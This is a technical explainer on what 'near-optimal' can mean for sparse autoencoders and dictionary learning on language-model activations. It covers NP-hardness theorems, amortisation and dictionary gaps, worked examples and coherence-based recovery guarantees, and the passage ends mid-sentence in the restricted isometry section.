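# What near-optimal means for dictionary learning when sparse approximation is NP-hard

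## The problem, and five things "near-optimal" can mean

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for writing each vector in a data set as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list. The list is the dictionary, each direction is an atom, and the weights for one vector, nearly all of them zero, are that vector's sparse code. Engineers have long used these methods to compress images and recover signals. More recently, interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained neural networks, have used them to break a language model's internal state into parts people can understand. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a dictionary by reconstructing the model's internal state from a sparse code. Finding the best dictionary and codes is NP-hard, so in general nobody can compare an SAE's dictionary and codes with the best ones.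 Anyone who calls an SAE near-optimal therefore has to specify what they are comparing it with.

### From neurons to sparse sums of directions

For each token of text (a word or piece of a word), every layer of a language model computes a vector of d numbers, called the activation. The dimension d is 768 in the small model Pythia-160M and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Interpreting such a vector one coordinate at a time, with each neuron as a unit of meaning, often fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

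One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) develops at length. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. At most d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, but if small deviations are allowed, the number that fits grows exponentially with d. These deviations cause interference, because an inner product with one feature's direction also includes a small contribution from every other active feature. The interference is tolerable only if few features are active at once.

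*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version called the linear representation hypothesis. An activation is approximately a weighted sum of atoms from a dictionary of m atoms, where m is much larger than d, no two atoms have an absolute cosine similarity above some small ε, and at most k of the weights are non-zero, with k far below m.

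With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights produce the same activation, so the weights can be recovered only if they are assumed to be sparse. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dimensions this takes when 100 of a million concepts are active at a time. Non-linear methods need roughly 920 dimensions to recover the active concepts, and a purely linear readout needs roughly 20,000. A typical transformer width of 4,096 falls between the two. These estimates set the unknown constants in the scaling formulas to one, so they indicate only orders of magnitude.

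We don't know how well real activations fit this picture. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that successful probes and steering experiments can support linear representation without establishing superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. So the best possible sparse reconstruction of real activations may well have nonzero error, and no one has a list of the true atoms to compare with.

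Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition. They found that neurons could still respond to several features, because a model often gets a lower loss by representing many features ambiguously than by representing a few cleanly. They then turned to decomposing the activations after training, which is mathematically the classic dictionary learning problem.

### The objective, and what an SAE changes in it

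Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *DB-KSVD*, state the problem in its standard form. Put n activations side by side as the columns of a d × n matrix Y. Let D be a d × m matrix whose columns are the atoms, and X an m × n matrix whose columns are the codes. Then solve

$$\min_{D,\,X}\ \|Y-DX\|_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d_j\|_2=1 \text{ for every atom},\qquad \|x_i\|_0\le k \text{ for every code}.$$

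The goal is to minimise the sum of squared reconstruction errors over all activations, and $\|x_i\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries of a code. Classical algorithms alternate between two steps until the error stops falling. They first fix D and look for a good code for each activation, which is sparse approximation and is NP-hard by itself. They then fix the pattern of non-zeros and improve the atoms.

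The optimum depends on m and k, so two errors can be compared as distances from an optimum only when both m and k match. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note that in the extreme case, with k = 1 and unlimited atoms, a dictionary can have an atom at every data point and reconstruct the data perfectly without revealing any structure.

An SAE replaces the search for codes with a formula. Its encoder, one linear layer followed by a simple non-linearity, maps any activation x straight to a code, and its decoder is the dictionary:

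$$z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x = Dz+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Gradient descent trains the encoder weights, the biases and the dictionary together. In Bricken and colleagues' version, σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and the training loss is the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm of the code (the sum of its absolute values). They chose a weak encoder partly because it scales to billions of activations and partly because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong". An iterative solver could recover features from an activation that the language model, with its own simple layers, cannot use.

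The L1 penalty stands in for the count of non-zeros, but it also shrinks the coefficients. If an activation is exactly c times one atom, minimising (c − z)² + λz gives z = c − λ/2, so the coefficient is too small by λ/2 even when the data has no noise. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) concludes that, in practice, the reported strengths of features are systematically too low.

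TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest encoder outputs and setting the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2014) introduced the method in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models. Gao and colleagues' code adds a ReLU, which makes almost no difference because the k largest outputs are nearly always positive.

Several different minimisation problems thus go by the same name:

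| Version | Where the codes come from | How sparsity enters | What is minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint L0 problem | free choice for each input, either sign | at most k non-zeros | squared error |
| Joint L1 problem | free choice for each input, non-negative | penalty λ on the sum of coefficients | error plus penalty |
| ReLU SAE | one-layer encoder, non-negative | penalty λ on the sum of coefficients | error plus penalty |
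| TopK SAE | one-layer encoder, non-negative in practice | the k largest outputs stay | squared error |

Some of the optima can be ranked. A TopK SAE can never do better than the joint L0 problem with the same m and k, because the joint problem allows every code the encoder can produce. Forbidding negative coefficients can raise the optimum but never lower it. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries trained under this restriction often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms, one for each sign of what could have been a single direction. The optima in the L0 and L1 rows can't be ranked against each other because the two problems minimise different quantities.

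The unit-length rule also matters more in some rows than in others. Under a limit on the number of non-zeros, it doesn't affect the achievable error, since doubling an atom and halving its coefficients changes neither the error nor the count. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains why the rule is essential under an L1 penalty: without it, one could keep lowering the loss by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the codes.

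Dorrell's own theory concerns the joint L1 problem, without the encoder. In some settings a standard SAE solves that problem exactly, but in general the encoder adds a constraint and the solutions differ. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) illustrates how easily a result about one problem can be misapplied to the other. An earlier proof shows that, for data with just two features and freely chosen codes, the optimal dictionary merges features, with one atom on the parent feature and the other on the direction of the two features combined. In the experiment, ReLU SAEs trained on data with 256 features showed no such merging. This does not imply that training missed the optimum, because the proof concerned a different objective and different data.

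### Splitting the shortfall in two

Suppose an SAE has dictionary D and its encoder produces codes $X_{\text{enc}}$ with at most k non-zeros each. Write E(D, X) for the mean squared error, $X_D$ for the best codes that D allows under the same limit, and E* for the optimum over all dictionaries and codes. Then

$$E(D,X_{\text{enc}})-E^{*}=\underbrace{E(D,X_{\text{enc}})-E(D,X_D)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}+\underbrace{E(D,X_D)-E^{*}}_{\text{dictionary gap}}.$$

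Neither term can be negative. The amortisation gap is the excess error from computing codes with one fast formula for every input. It is called "amortised" because the effort goes into training and is then spread over all later uses. The dictionary gap is the excess error that would remain if a perfect solver replaced the encoder. The same identity holds for the L1 versions if E includes the penalty.

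O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the amortisation gap cannot vanish in a broad class of cases. Their theorem applies when the true codes have at most K non-zeros, with K at least 2, and are projected into fewer dimensions than there are atoms, through a dictionary that allows compressed sensing to recover them. An encoder with one linear layer followed by a fixed non-linearity then cannot recover all the codes correctly. The linear layer's outputs span no more dimensions than the activation has, while the true codes span as many dimensions as there are atoms, and the non-linearity cannot make up the difference. Because the theorem is about all sparse codes at once, an encoder may still do well on the narrower range of codes in real data. The theorem also doesn't give the size of the gap.

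We can estimate the amortisation gap by keeping the trained dictionary, replacing the encoder with a slower solver, and measuring how much the error falls. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a greedy method that adds one atom at a time and refits all the coefficients after each addition. In one configuration, the encoder and OMP agreed on about 82% of the atoms, and OMP lowered the relative error by 0.024. Because OMP is a heuristic and may not find the best code, this reduction is a lower bound on the amortisation gap, and the remaining error is an upper bound on the dictionary gap.

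Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the swap on synthetic data with a known true dictionary to find out which gap matters more. When they ran FISTA, an iterative solver for the L1 coding problem, on the dictionaries of trained SAEs, recovery of the true codes hardly improved. Given the true dictionary, the same solver recovered the codes almost perfectly, with an average correlation of at least 0.95 for up to 10,000 latent variables. They conclude that the SAE's dictionary is the limiting factor. But they measured agreement with the true codes, and a dictionary can be far from the true one and still reconstruct well, so the result does not translate directly into the two terms of the formula.

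Gradient descent shapes the dictionary through the encoder, so a weak encoder can also harm the atoms. Swapping the encoder after training counts that harm as part of the dictionary gap. Nelson and colleagues instead changed the encoder used during training, giving it five refinement steps rather than the one in a normal SAE. Mean squared error fell from 0.318 to 0.001 on one kind of synthetic data, and from 0.179 to 0.148 on activations from Pythia-160M, with 4,096 atoms and k = 40.

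On Pythia, the standard TopK SAE with the same number of atoms and the same k had an error of 0.166. A solution with coefficients of either sign achieved 0.148. The joint L0 optimum for such coefficients is no higher than that, so the TopK SAE's error is at least 12% above the optimum. The exact gap is unknown, as is how much of it a non-negative code could remove.

### A three-atom example

A case small enough to solve by hand shows how a reasonable method misses the best code, and how much the verdict on it depends on the measure. Take three atoms in three dimensions,

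$$a_1=(1,0,0),\qquad a_2=(0,1,0),\qquad a_3=\tfrac{1}{1.5}(1,1,0.5),$$

the input x = (1, 1, 0), whose squared length is 2, and k = 2. The best code is plain: a₁ + a₂ equals x and the error is zero.

OMP starts with the atom that has the largest inner product with the input. The inner products are 1 for a₁, 1 for a₂ and 2/1.5 ≈ 1.33 for a₃, so it picks a₃, which points roughly towards the sum of the other two. The remainder is about (0.11, 0.11, −0.44). a₁ and a₂ tie on this remainder, and by symmetry either gives the same error, so suppose OMP picks a₁. Refitting both coefficients gives 0.2a₁ + 1.2a₃ = (1, 0.8, 0.4), which misses x by (0, 0.2, −0.4), a squared error of 0.2. OMP can't add a third atom to reduce this error.

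A TopK encoder whose weights are the atoms themselves ranks all the atoms once by inner product, and it also puts a₃ first. If it has no bias, it uses the raw inner products as coefficients. The result is much worse, because a₃ and a₁ overlap and each coefficient includes the shared part in full.

| Method | Code on (a₁, a₂, a₃) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best code with k = 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
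| OMP, or ranking followed by a refit | (0.2, 0, 1.2) | 0.2 |
| Ranking, raw inner products as coefficients | (1, 0, 1.33) | 1 |
| Best L1 code with λ = 0.1 | (0.85, 0.85, 0.15) | 0.0075 |

The last row is the exact optimum of the L1 coding problem on the same dictionary and input, and it uses all three atoms. Replacing some of a₁ and a₂ with a₃ lowers the total of the coefficients, so the optimum includes a little a₃ at any penalty between 0 and 2/3. Solving the L1 problem exactly therefore gives the wrong answer to the L0 problem here.

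OMP's error of 0.2 is 10% of the input's squared length, which many people would accept, but its ratio to the optimal error is infinite because the optimal error is 0. The ratio is also unstable. If the input moves slightly, to (1, 1, 0.05), the optimal error becomes 0.0025 and OMP's becomes 0.162, so the ratio drops from infinity to about 65 even though OMP does about as well as before.

All of the 0.2 is coding error, because the dictionary permits a perfect code for this input. The error comes from greedy selection among overlapping atoms. The example does not illustrate the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues, which requires more atoms than dimensions. With three independent atoms in three dimensions, a trained encoder can compute the exact code for every input by using the rows (1, 0, −2), (0, 1, −2) and (0, 0, 3) as weights instead of the atoms.

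### Five meanings

A claim that an SAE or any other dictionary learner is near-optimal can mean at least five things, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

1. Its error is within a proven factor of the optimum. Only a theorem can support this, with conditions that someone has checked on the data in hand.
2. Its error is within a computed gap of the optimum for this particular data set. This takes a lower bound, a number that no dictionary and codes of the given size can beat.
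3. No known method beats it. Comparisons with strong rivals on the same data, at equal m and k, can support this for as long as no better rival turns up.
4. It is close to a known true answer. This takes data that someone generated from a known dictionary, and a comparison of atoms and codes as well as errors.
5. Its reconstruction serves the language model as well as the original activation does. The test is to put the reconstruction in the activation's place and measure the model's loss on the next token.

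How useful a proven factor is depends on the size of the optimal error. If the best dictionary leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, a guarantee of twice the optimum ensures that at most 2% is unexplained, which is excellent. The same guarantee is worthless if the best dictionary leaves more than half unexplained, because predicting the mean activation already satisfies it. A computed absolute gap avoids this problem. It also doesn't become very large just because the optimum is near zero, as the ratio did in the three-atom case.

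Published claims sometimes mix these meanings. Valentin and colleagues scaled a classical alternating algorithm to millions of activations and found that it performs about as well as SAEs on a set of benchmarks. They suggest that SAEs therefore find strong solutions, and that both methods may be close to the theoretical limits. The similar performance is good evidence for near-optimality in the third sense, especially because the two algorithms work so differently. It is weaker evidence for the second sense, because two methods can stop improving at the same level for a shared reason, such as greedy or one-pass coding on overlapping atoms, and because the benchmarks mostly measure something other than reconstruction error.

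## What the hardness theorems rule out, and what they leave open

Several theorems show that no fast algorithm for sparse approximation can guarantee an error within a fixed factor of the optimum on every input, unless a belief that almost all computer scientists hold is wrong. A related theorem covers dictionary learning. Most of the conclusions people commonly draw about SAEs from these theorems don't follow.

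### What NP-hard means

Computer scientists call an algorithm fast, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that fast algorithms solve on every input. The class NP contains those where a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking one choice is easy, but with n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to search.

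A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. If P and NP differ, which nobody has proved, every fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some inputs.

The usual way to prove that a new problem is NP-hard is by a reduction, a fast algorithm that turns any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one, so that solving the new instance also solves the original.

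### Natarajan's reduction

Balas Natarajan gave the classic proof that sparse approximation is NP-hard in *Sparse Approximate Solutions to Linear Systems* (1995). Given a dictionary, a target vector and an error tolerance, the task is to find the code with the fewest non-zeros whose error is below the tolerance. Natarajan started from an NP-complete problem called exact cover by 3-sets, as Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014) recount in *Variable Selection is Hard*. In that problem, we are given 3q elements and a list of triples, and the task is to decide whether some q of the triples together contain every element exactly once.

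The construction is short.

1. Give each element its own coordinate, so the dimension is 3q.
2. Turn each triple into an atom with a 1 in the coordinates of its three elements and 0 elsewhere.
3. Let the target be the vector of all ones.
4. Ask whether some code with at most q non-zeros reproduces the target.

If an exact cover exists, putting a coefficient of 1 on each of its triples reproduces the target. Conversely, suppose some q atoms reproduce it. They must reach all 3q coordinates, and each reaches only three, so no two of them can overlap. They therefore form an exact cover. (These atoms have length √3, but rescaling them to unit length changes only the coefficients.)

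Suppose there are six elements and the triples are A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6}, C = {1, 2, 4} and D = {3, 4, 5}. The target is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which has squared length 6, and k = 2.

| Pair of atoms | Coordinates shared | Coordinates missed | Lowest squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and D, B and C, or C and D | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| A and C, or B and D | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |

Only the exact cover, A and B, gives zero error. OMP begins with a four-way tie because every atom has the same inner product with the target. It finds the cover if it picks A or B first, but ends with an error of 1.5 if it picks C or D. If B is changed to {2, 5, 6}, no pair covers all six elements, and the lowest achievable error rises from 0 to 1.5.

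Every instance of the construction has a jump of this kind. Any q atoms that don't form an exact cover miss at least one coordinate, which adds at least 1 to the squared error, so the optimum is either 0 or at least 1. An algorithm guaranteed to come within a factor of 1,000, or any other finite factor, of the best error would have to return a solution with zero error whenever the optimum is 0, and would therefore solve exact cover. The problem remains hard when negative coefficients are forbidden, because the code for an exact cover has only positive ones.

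Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda proved a similar result in 1997, in *Adaptive Greedy Approximations*.

### Allowing more atoms, more error or less overlap

One might hope to escape these results by asking for less. Perhaps the algorithm could use more atoms than the optimum does and still leave some error. Foster and colleagues showed that the problem stays hard even with both allowances. In their version, the dictionary has m atoms in d dimensions with entries 0 and 1, and some k atoms are guaranteed to reproduce the all-ones target exactly. Their first theorem lets the algorithm use k(1 − δ) ln m atoms and leave a squared error of d^(1−δ), for any δ between 0 and 1. For comparison, a code of all zeros has an error of d. With 4,096 atoms, ln m is about 8.3, so for small δ the algorithm could use over 160 atoms where 20 suffice. (The theorem concerns growing problems, so this figure only indicates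 scale.)

The proof uses an earlier reduction from satisfiability to covering problems. If the formula is satisfiable, k disjoint sets cover every element. If it isn't, any k(1 − δ) ln m sets leave some element uncovered. One uncovered element adds only 1 to the squared error, which may be within the permitted error, so Foster and colleagues stack r copies of the dictionary. Each missed coordinate then appears r times and adds r to the squared error, which exceeds the permitted amount when r is large enough. With a later version of the covering reduction, the theorem assumes only P ≠ NP.

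Their main theorem is stronger because it raises the permitted multiple of k to roughly 2^(log^(1−δ) m), which grows faster than any power of log m but slower than any power of m. It also requires a stronger assumption, that some problems in NP have no randomised algorithm running in quasi-polynomial time (n raised to a power of log n). They extended the theorem to targets with added Gaussian noise.

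Sparse approximation also remains hard when atoms overlap only slightly. Overlap can be measured by cosine similarity, which is 2/3 for A and C in the six-element example. Çivril (2018), in *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries*, limited the coherence, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms, and studied the task of minimising the error of one code with at most k non-zeros. However small a constant the limit is, no fast algorithm can guarantee an error within any factor of the optimum that depends only on k, unless P = NP.

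Çivril also considered coherence limits that shrink as k grows. At coherence k^(−1+ε), for any fixed ε > 0, no fast algorithm comes within a constant factor unless Unique Games has a fast algorithm, which Çivril noted that known techniques did not provide. Known guarantees for OMP hold up to a coherence of around 1/k, so the gap between the hard cases and the solvable ones is small.

These limits apply to the worst dictionary at a given coherence. Çivril built "very special deterministic matrices" for the proof and noted that the results imply nothing about compressed sensing, where engineers typically use random dictionaries.

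### Learning the dictionary as well

The hardness of coding does not by itself make dictionary learning hard. Someone choosing both dictionary and codes could avoid the dictionaries on which coding is difficult. Tillmann (2014) makes this point in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning* and supplies a separate proof. The problem there is

$$\min_{D,X}\ \|X\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad DX=Y,$$

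where ‖X‖₀ counts the non-zeros in all the codes together. The number of atoms is fixed below the number of data vectors, and reconstruction must be exact.

Tillmann reduces matrix sparsification to dictionary learning. In matrix sparsification, we are given a matrix Y of full row rank and want an invertible matrix B for which BY has as few non-zeros as possible. If D = B⁻¹ and X = BY, then DX = Y, so finding the sparsest codes X is the same as finding the best B. Matrix sparsification is NP-hard even when every entry of Y is 0 or 1, so the hardness doesn't depend on entries of very different sizes. Dictionary learning remains NP-hard when the length of the atoms is limited.

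The reduction also preserves the number of non-zeros, so hardness of approximation carries over. No fast algorithm can always get within a factor of 2^(log^(1−ε) d) of the fewest non-zeros, for any ε > 0, unless every problem in NP has a deterministic quasi-polynomial algorithm. As a rough indication of scale only, for d = 2,304, the width of Gemma-2-2B, this factor is about 10 at ε = 0.5 and about 440 at ε = 0.1, using base-2 logarithms.

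Tillmann's problem differs from the one an SAE addresses. It allows no error and minimises the total number of non-zeros, while the joint L0 problem fixes the number of non-zeros per code and minimises error. A factor of 10 in non-zeros doesn't translate into any particular factor in mean squared error. The hard cases in Tillmann's proof also have exactly as many atoms as dimensions, whereas SAEs usually have many more. Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo (2014) gave another NP-hardness proof for dictionary learning, by reduction from a graph problem called densest cut.

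| Result | What is fixed | What the algorithm minimises or must achieve | What no fast algorithm can guarantee | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan | dictionary, target, error tolerance | fewest non-zeros in one code | the exact optimum | P ≠ NP |
| Foster and colleagues, first theorem | dictionary, target; k atoms suffice | few non-zeros and low error together | k(1 − δ) ln m atoms with squared error d^(1−δ) | P ≠ NP |
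| Foster and colleagues, main theorem | the same | the same | about k · 2^(log^(1−δ) m) atoms, with some error allowed | NP lacks randomised quasi-polynomial algorithms |
| Çivril, constant coherence | dictionary, target, k | lowest error of one code | any factor depending only on k | P ≠ NP |
| Çivril, coherence k^(−1+ε) | dictionary, target, k | lowest error of one code | any constant factor | Unique Games has no fast algorithm |
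| Tillmann | data, number of atoms, zero error | fewest non-zeros in all codes | a factor of 2^(log^(1−ε) d) | NP lacks deterministic quasi-polynomial algorithms |

None of these theorems is about finding the best TopK SAE, whose codes must come from a one-layer encoder.

### Exhaustive search, and whether anything beats it

The simplest exact way to code one activation is to try every set of k atoms and fit the coefficients by least squares. With 4,096 atoms and k = 3, there are about 11 billion sets, which is feasible for a handful of activations. With k = 20, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ sets, and a computer testing a billion per second would need around 2 × 10³⁷ years to code one activation.

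For any fixed k, exhaustive search takes roughly mᵏ steps, which is polynomial in m. The NP-hardness proofs apply only when k grows with the size of the problem. For fixed k, the useful question is whether some algorithm can lower the exponent.

*The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression* (Gupte and Vaikuntanathan, 2021) showed that for k ≥ 4 the exponent can't fall below k by any constant amount, provided the same is true of min-weight k-clique, the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes whose edges have the smallest total weight. In the reduction, each node becomes an atom and each edge of weight w becomes a coordinate, where the two endpoint atoms have the entry 2√w and the target has √w. With coefficients of 1, choosing both endpoints leaves a squared error of 9w at that coordinate, while choosing one or neither leaves w. Further coordinates force the coefficients to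 be close to 1 and penalise pairs of nodes that no edge connects. The atoms in the best code therefore correspond to the nodes of the lightest clique.

The assumption about cliques turned out to be false. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, based on an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude discovered. Their result implies that one can solve min-weight k-clique polynomially faster than by exhaustive search, though the improvement in the exponent is tiny.

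Gupte and Vaikuntanathan had also offered a second basis for their result, the lattice problem of finding which subset of n given vectors has the sum closest to a target. They assumed that no algorithm solves this problem in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. For Euclidean distance, the new algorithm disproves this assumption too. The squared distance is a quadratic function of n yes-or-no choices about which vectors to include. The algorithm divides these choices into three groups, creates a node for each of the 2^(n/3) settings of each group, and searches for the triangle with the smallest total weight. Alman and Vassilevska Williams made that search polynomially faster than checking all 2ⁿ triangles.

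So there is no longer good evidence that exhaustive search is the best possible method for sparse approximation at fixed k. This does not directly give a faster method, because the reductions turn clique and lattice problems into sparse approximation and not the reverse. There is still evidence for an older, weaker bound. Har-Peled, Indyk and Mahabadi showed that beating about m^(k/2) steps would refute the k-SUM conjecture, which concerns finding k numbers that add up to zero. Alman and Vassilevska Williams could not improve on the known algorithms for k-SUM when k is 4 or more. With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, m^(k/2) is still about 10³⁶.

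The other refutations of autumn 2026 do not affect the theorems in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow algorithms for satisfiability must be. According to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026), the new algorithms take 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps on formulas with n variables. This is only slightly faster than exponential and far slower than quasi-polynomial, so the assumptions behind the results of Tillmann and of Foster and colleagues remain plausible.

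### From the worst case to a trained SAE

These theorems show that, unless P = NP, no fast coding method can have a proven approximation factor that holds for every dictionary and every input. A proof that an SAE is within some factor of the optimum therefore has to use a property of the data or the dictionary.

The hardness theorems don't show that any particular SAE is far from optimal. A hardness theorem implies that each fast algorithm fails on some inputs, and the proofs construct those inputs from logical formulas and covering problems. A language model's activations come from text and training, and no one has shown that they resemble the constructed inputs. The activations may still be hard, because inputs don't have to be specially constructed to defeat an algorithm. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan cite work by Kelner and co-authors that found random instances of sparse regression on which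 one family of methods, preconditioned Lasso, fails.

In the theorems, the dictionary is part of the input, so the adversary can choose it. By contrast, a trained SAE uses one dictionary for millions of activations, and someone could spend a long time analysing it in advance. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan studied this situation by allowing unlimited preprocessing of the dictionary. They proved hardness for some error measures, but not for squared error, and their proof relied on a strong form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that is now known to be false.

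The theorems concern problems that count non-zeros, so they do not directly apply to ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Once the dictionary is fixed, the L1 coding problem is convex, and standard algorithms solve it to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. A researcher can therefore measure the amortisation gap for the L1 objective almost exactly. Choosing the dictionary under an L1 penalty is still a non-convex problem, but Tillmann's theorem does not cover it.

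NP-hardness also doesn't excuse an SAE's errors, because practical methods can do better. Many polynomial-time methods are slower than a single encoder pass but far faster than exhaustive search. For example, refitting the chosen coefficients by least squares, as in the three-atom example, improves the approximation with little extra compute.

The theorems also don't rule out computing a lower bound for a particular input. In the altered six-element example, every two triples share an element, so any pair misses at least one coordinate and no code with two atoms can have a squared error below 1. This proves the bound without a search over coefficients. Unless NP equals coNP, which few complexity theorists expect, such short proofs can't exist for every exact cover instance that has no cover. For a given activation and dictionary, a method such as branch and bound may still find a useful bound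 after examining only a small fraction of the 7 × 10⁵³ sets.

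## Guarantees that hold when the dictionary is well behaved

The hardness proofs depend on dictionaries whose atoms overlap. If the atoms overlap little enough, fast methods such as OMP and L1 minimisation provably find the best code. These theorems are the natural basis for claiming near-optimality in the first sense, within a proven factor of the optimum. They don't apply to trained SAEs, partly because one pair of similar atoms anywhere in the dictionary voids most of the guarantees.

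### Exact recovery when atoms barely overlap

Write μ for the dictionary's coherence. Tropp (2004), in *Greed is Good*, considered inputs that are exact combinations of k atoms and proved that two methods recover the sparsest code whenever

$$k<\tfrac12\left(1+\frac1\mu\right).$$

The two methods are OMP and basis pursuit. Basis pursuit finds the code with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among those that reproduce the input exactly.

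To prove the guarantee for OMP, let C be the size of the input's largest coefficient. The input's inner product with the atom that has this coefficient is at least C − (k − 1)μC, because each of the other k − 1 atoms can cancel at most μC. Its inner product with any atom outside the k is at most kμC. So OMP picks one of the k correct atoms if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which is the condition above. After the refit, what remains of the input is still a combination of the same k atoms, so the same argument applies at every later step.

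Tropp also gives a sharper test for a particular set of atoms. The test finds the best approximation of each outside atom by a combination of the atoms in the set, then adds up the absolute values of the coefficients. If the sum is below 1 for every outside atom, both methods recover every input built from the set. In the three-atom example, the best approximation of a₃ by a₁ and a₂ has coefficients of 2/3 each, so the sum is 4/3 and the test fails. Tropp proved that if codes with k atoms are unique, a failure of this kind means that OMP gets some input wrong, which in this example includes (1, 1, 0).

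OMP still finds the exact code whenever a₁ and a₂ have opposite signs, or when one is more than twice the other in magnitude. These cases cover about 80% of the directions in the plane of a₁ and a₂. Basis pursuit never fails here, because three independent atoms allow only one exact code for each input.

### What 2,304 dimensions allow

A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions can't have a coherence of zero. The Welch bound gives the lowest value that m atoms in d dimensions could possibly have:

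$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d\,(m-1)}}.$$

Valentin and colleagues combined this bound with the recovery condition to see how many active features the theory can cover. The table shows the calculation for the widths of Gemma-2-2B (2,304) and Pythia-160M (768).

| Dictionary | Coherence | Largest k with guaranteed exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 atoms, d = 2,304 | at least 0.0138 | 36 |
| 16,384 atoms, d = 2,304 | at least 0.0193 | 26 |
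| 65,536 atoms, d = 2,304 | at least 0.0205 | 24 |
| 4,096 atoms, d = 768 | at least 0.0325 | 15 |
| Any dictionary with two atoms at cosine 0.9 | at least 0.9 | 1 |
| The three-atom example | 0.667 | 1 |

The first four rows are upper limits because they assume the least coherent dictionary possible. Typical dictionaries are much more coherent. If 4,096 atoms point in random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the most similar of their 8.4 million pairs will have a cosine of about 0.11, and the guarantees will hold only for k up to four or five.

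Actual SAEs often use a k above even the ceilings. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven SAEs on Gemma-2-2B whose L0 ranged from 305 to 469. Nor could any dictionary meet the condition in the experiment on Pythia-160M by Nelson and colleagues, which used 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions and k = 40. The sparsest codes at such k can still be unique. Every code with k atoms is unique if no 2k atoms are linearly dependent, which is possible in 2,304 dimensions for k up to 1,152.

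Trained dictionaries are also far from the ceilings. Nelson and colleagues point out that SAEs often learn pairs of nearly opposite atoms, which have almost the maximum absolute cosine similarity, so the recovery condition covers only k = 1. That case is trivial because the best single atom is always the one with the largest absolute inner product. Valentin and colleagues found that the classical K-SVD algorithm also produces highly coherent dictionaries by default. Applying the theorem to opposite pairs in SAEs is somewhat unfair, because it allows coefficients of either sign, which makes an atom and its opposite interchangeable, whereas an SAE with non-negative codes can distinguish them.

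An SAE's encoder also differs from OMP. Suppose it ranks the atoms once by their absolute inner product with the input, using the atoms themselves as weights. The argument used for OMP then guarantees the right selection only if the smallest coefficient is more than (2k − 1)μ times the largest. For k = 20 and the lowest possible coherence with 4,096 atoms, the smallest coefficient must be more than 54% of the largest. A trained encoder can use better weights, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

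### Inputs that are only roughly sparse

Real activations are almost never exact combinations of k atoms. Tropp proved that for any input, if k ≤ 1/(3μ), the length of OMP's error is at most √(1 + 6k) times that of the best code with k atoms. The squared error is therefore at most 1 + 6k times that of the best code.

At the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, this guarantee covers k up to 24. At k = 20, it bounds OMP's squared error at 121 times that of the best code. If the best code leaves 1% of the input's squared length unexplained, the bound for OMP is 121%, which is more than the 100% that a code of all zeros leaves. The guarantee is informative only if the best code leaves less than about 0.8%. Tropp recommends reading it as a qualitative result.

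*Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) cites earlier analyses of greedy algorithms that improve the factor on squared error to 1 plus a constant times μ²k. For the same ideal dictionary with k = 20, μ²k is about 0.004, so greedy coding is almost optimal unless the constant is large. But these results also require a coherence no larger than about 1/k, and this condition limits the coherence theorems more than the factor does.

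### Restricted isometry

Coherence depends on the single worst pair of atoms. The restricted isometry property looks at groups of atoms instead. A dictionary has the property at level δ if

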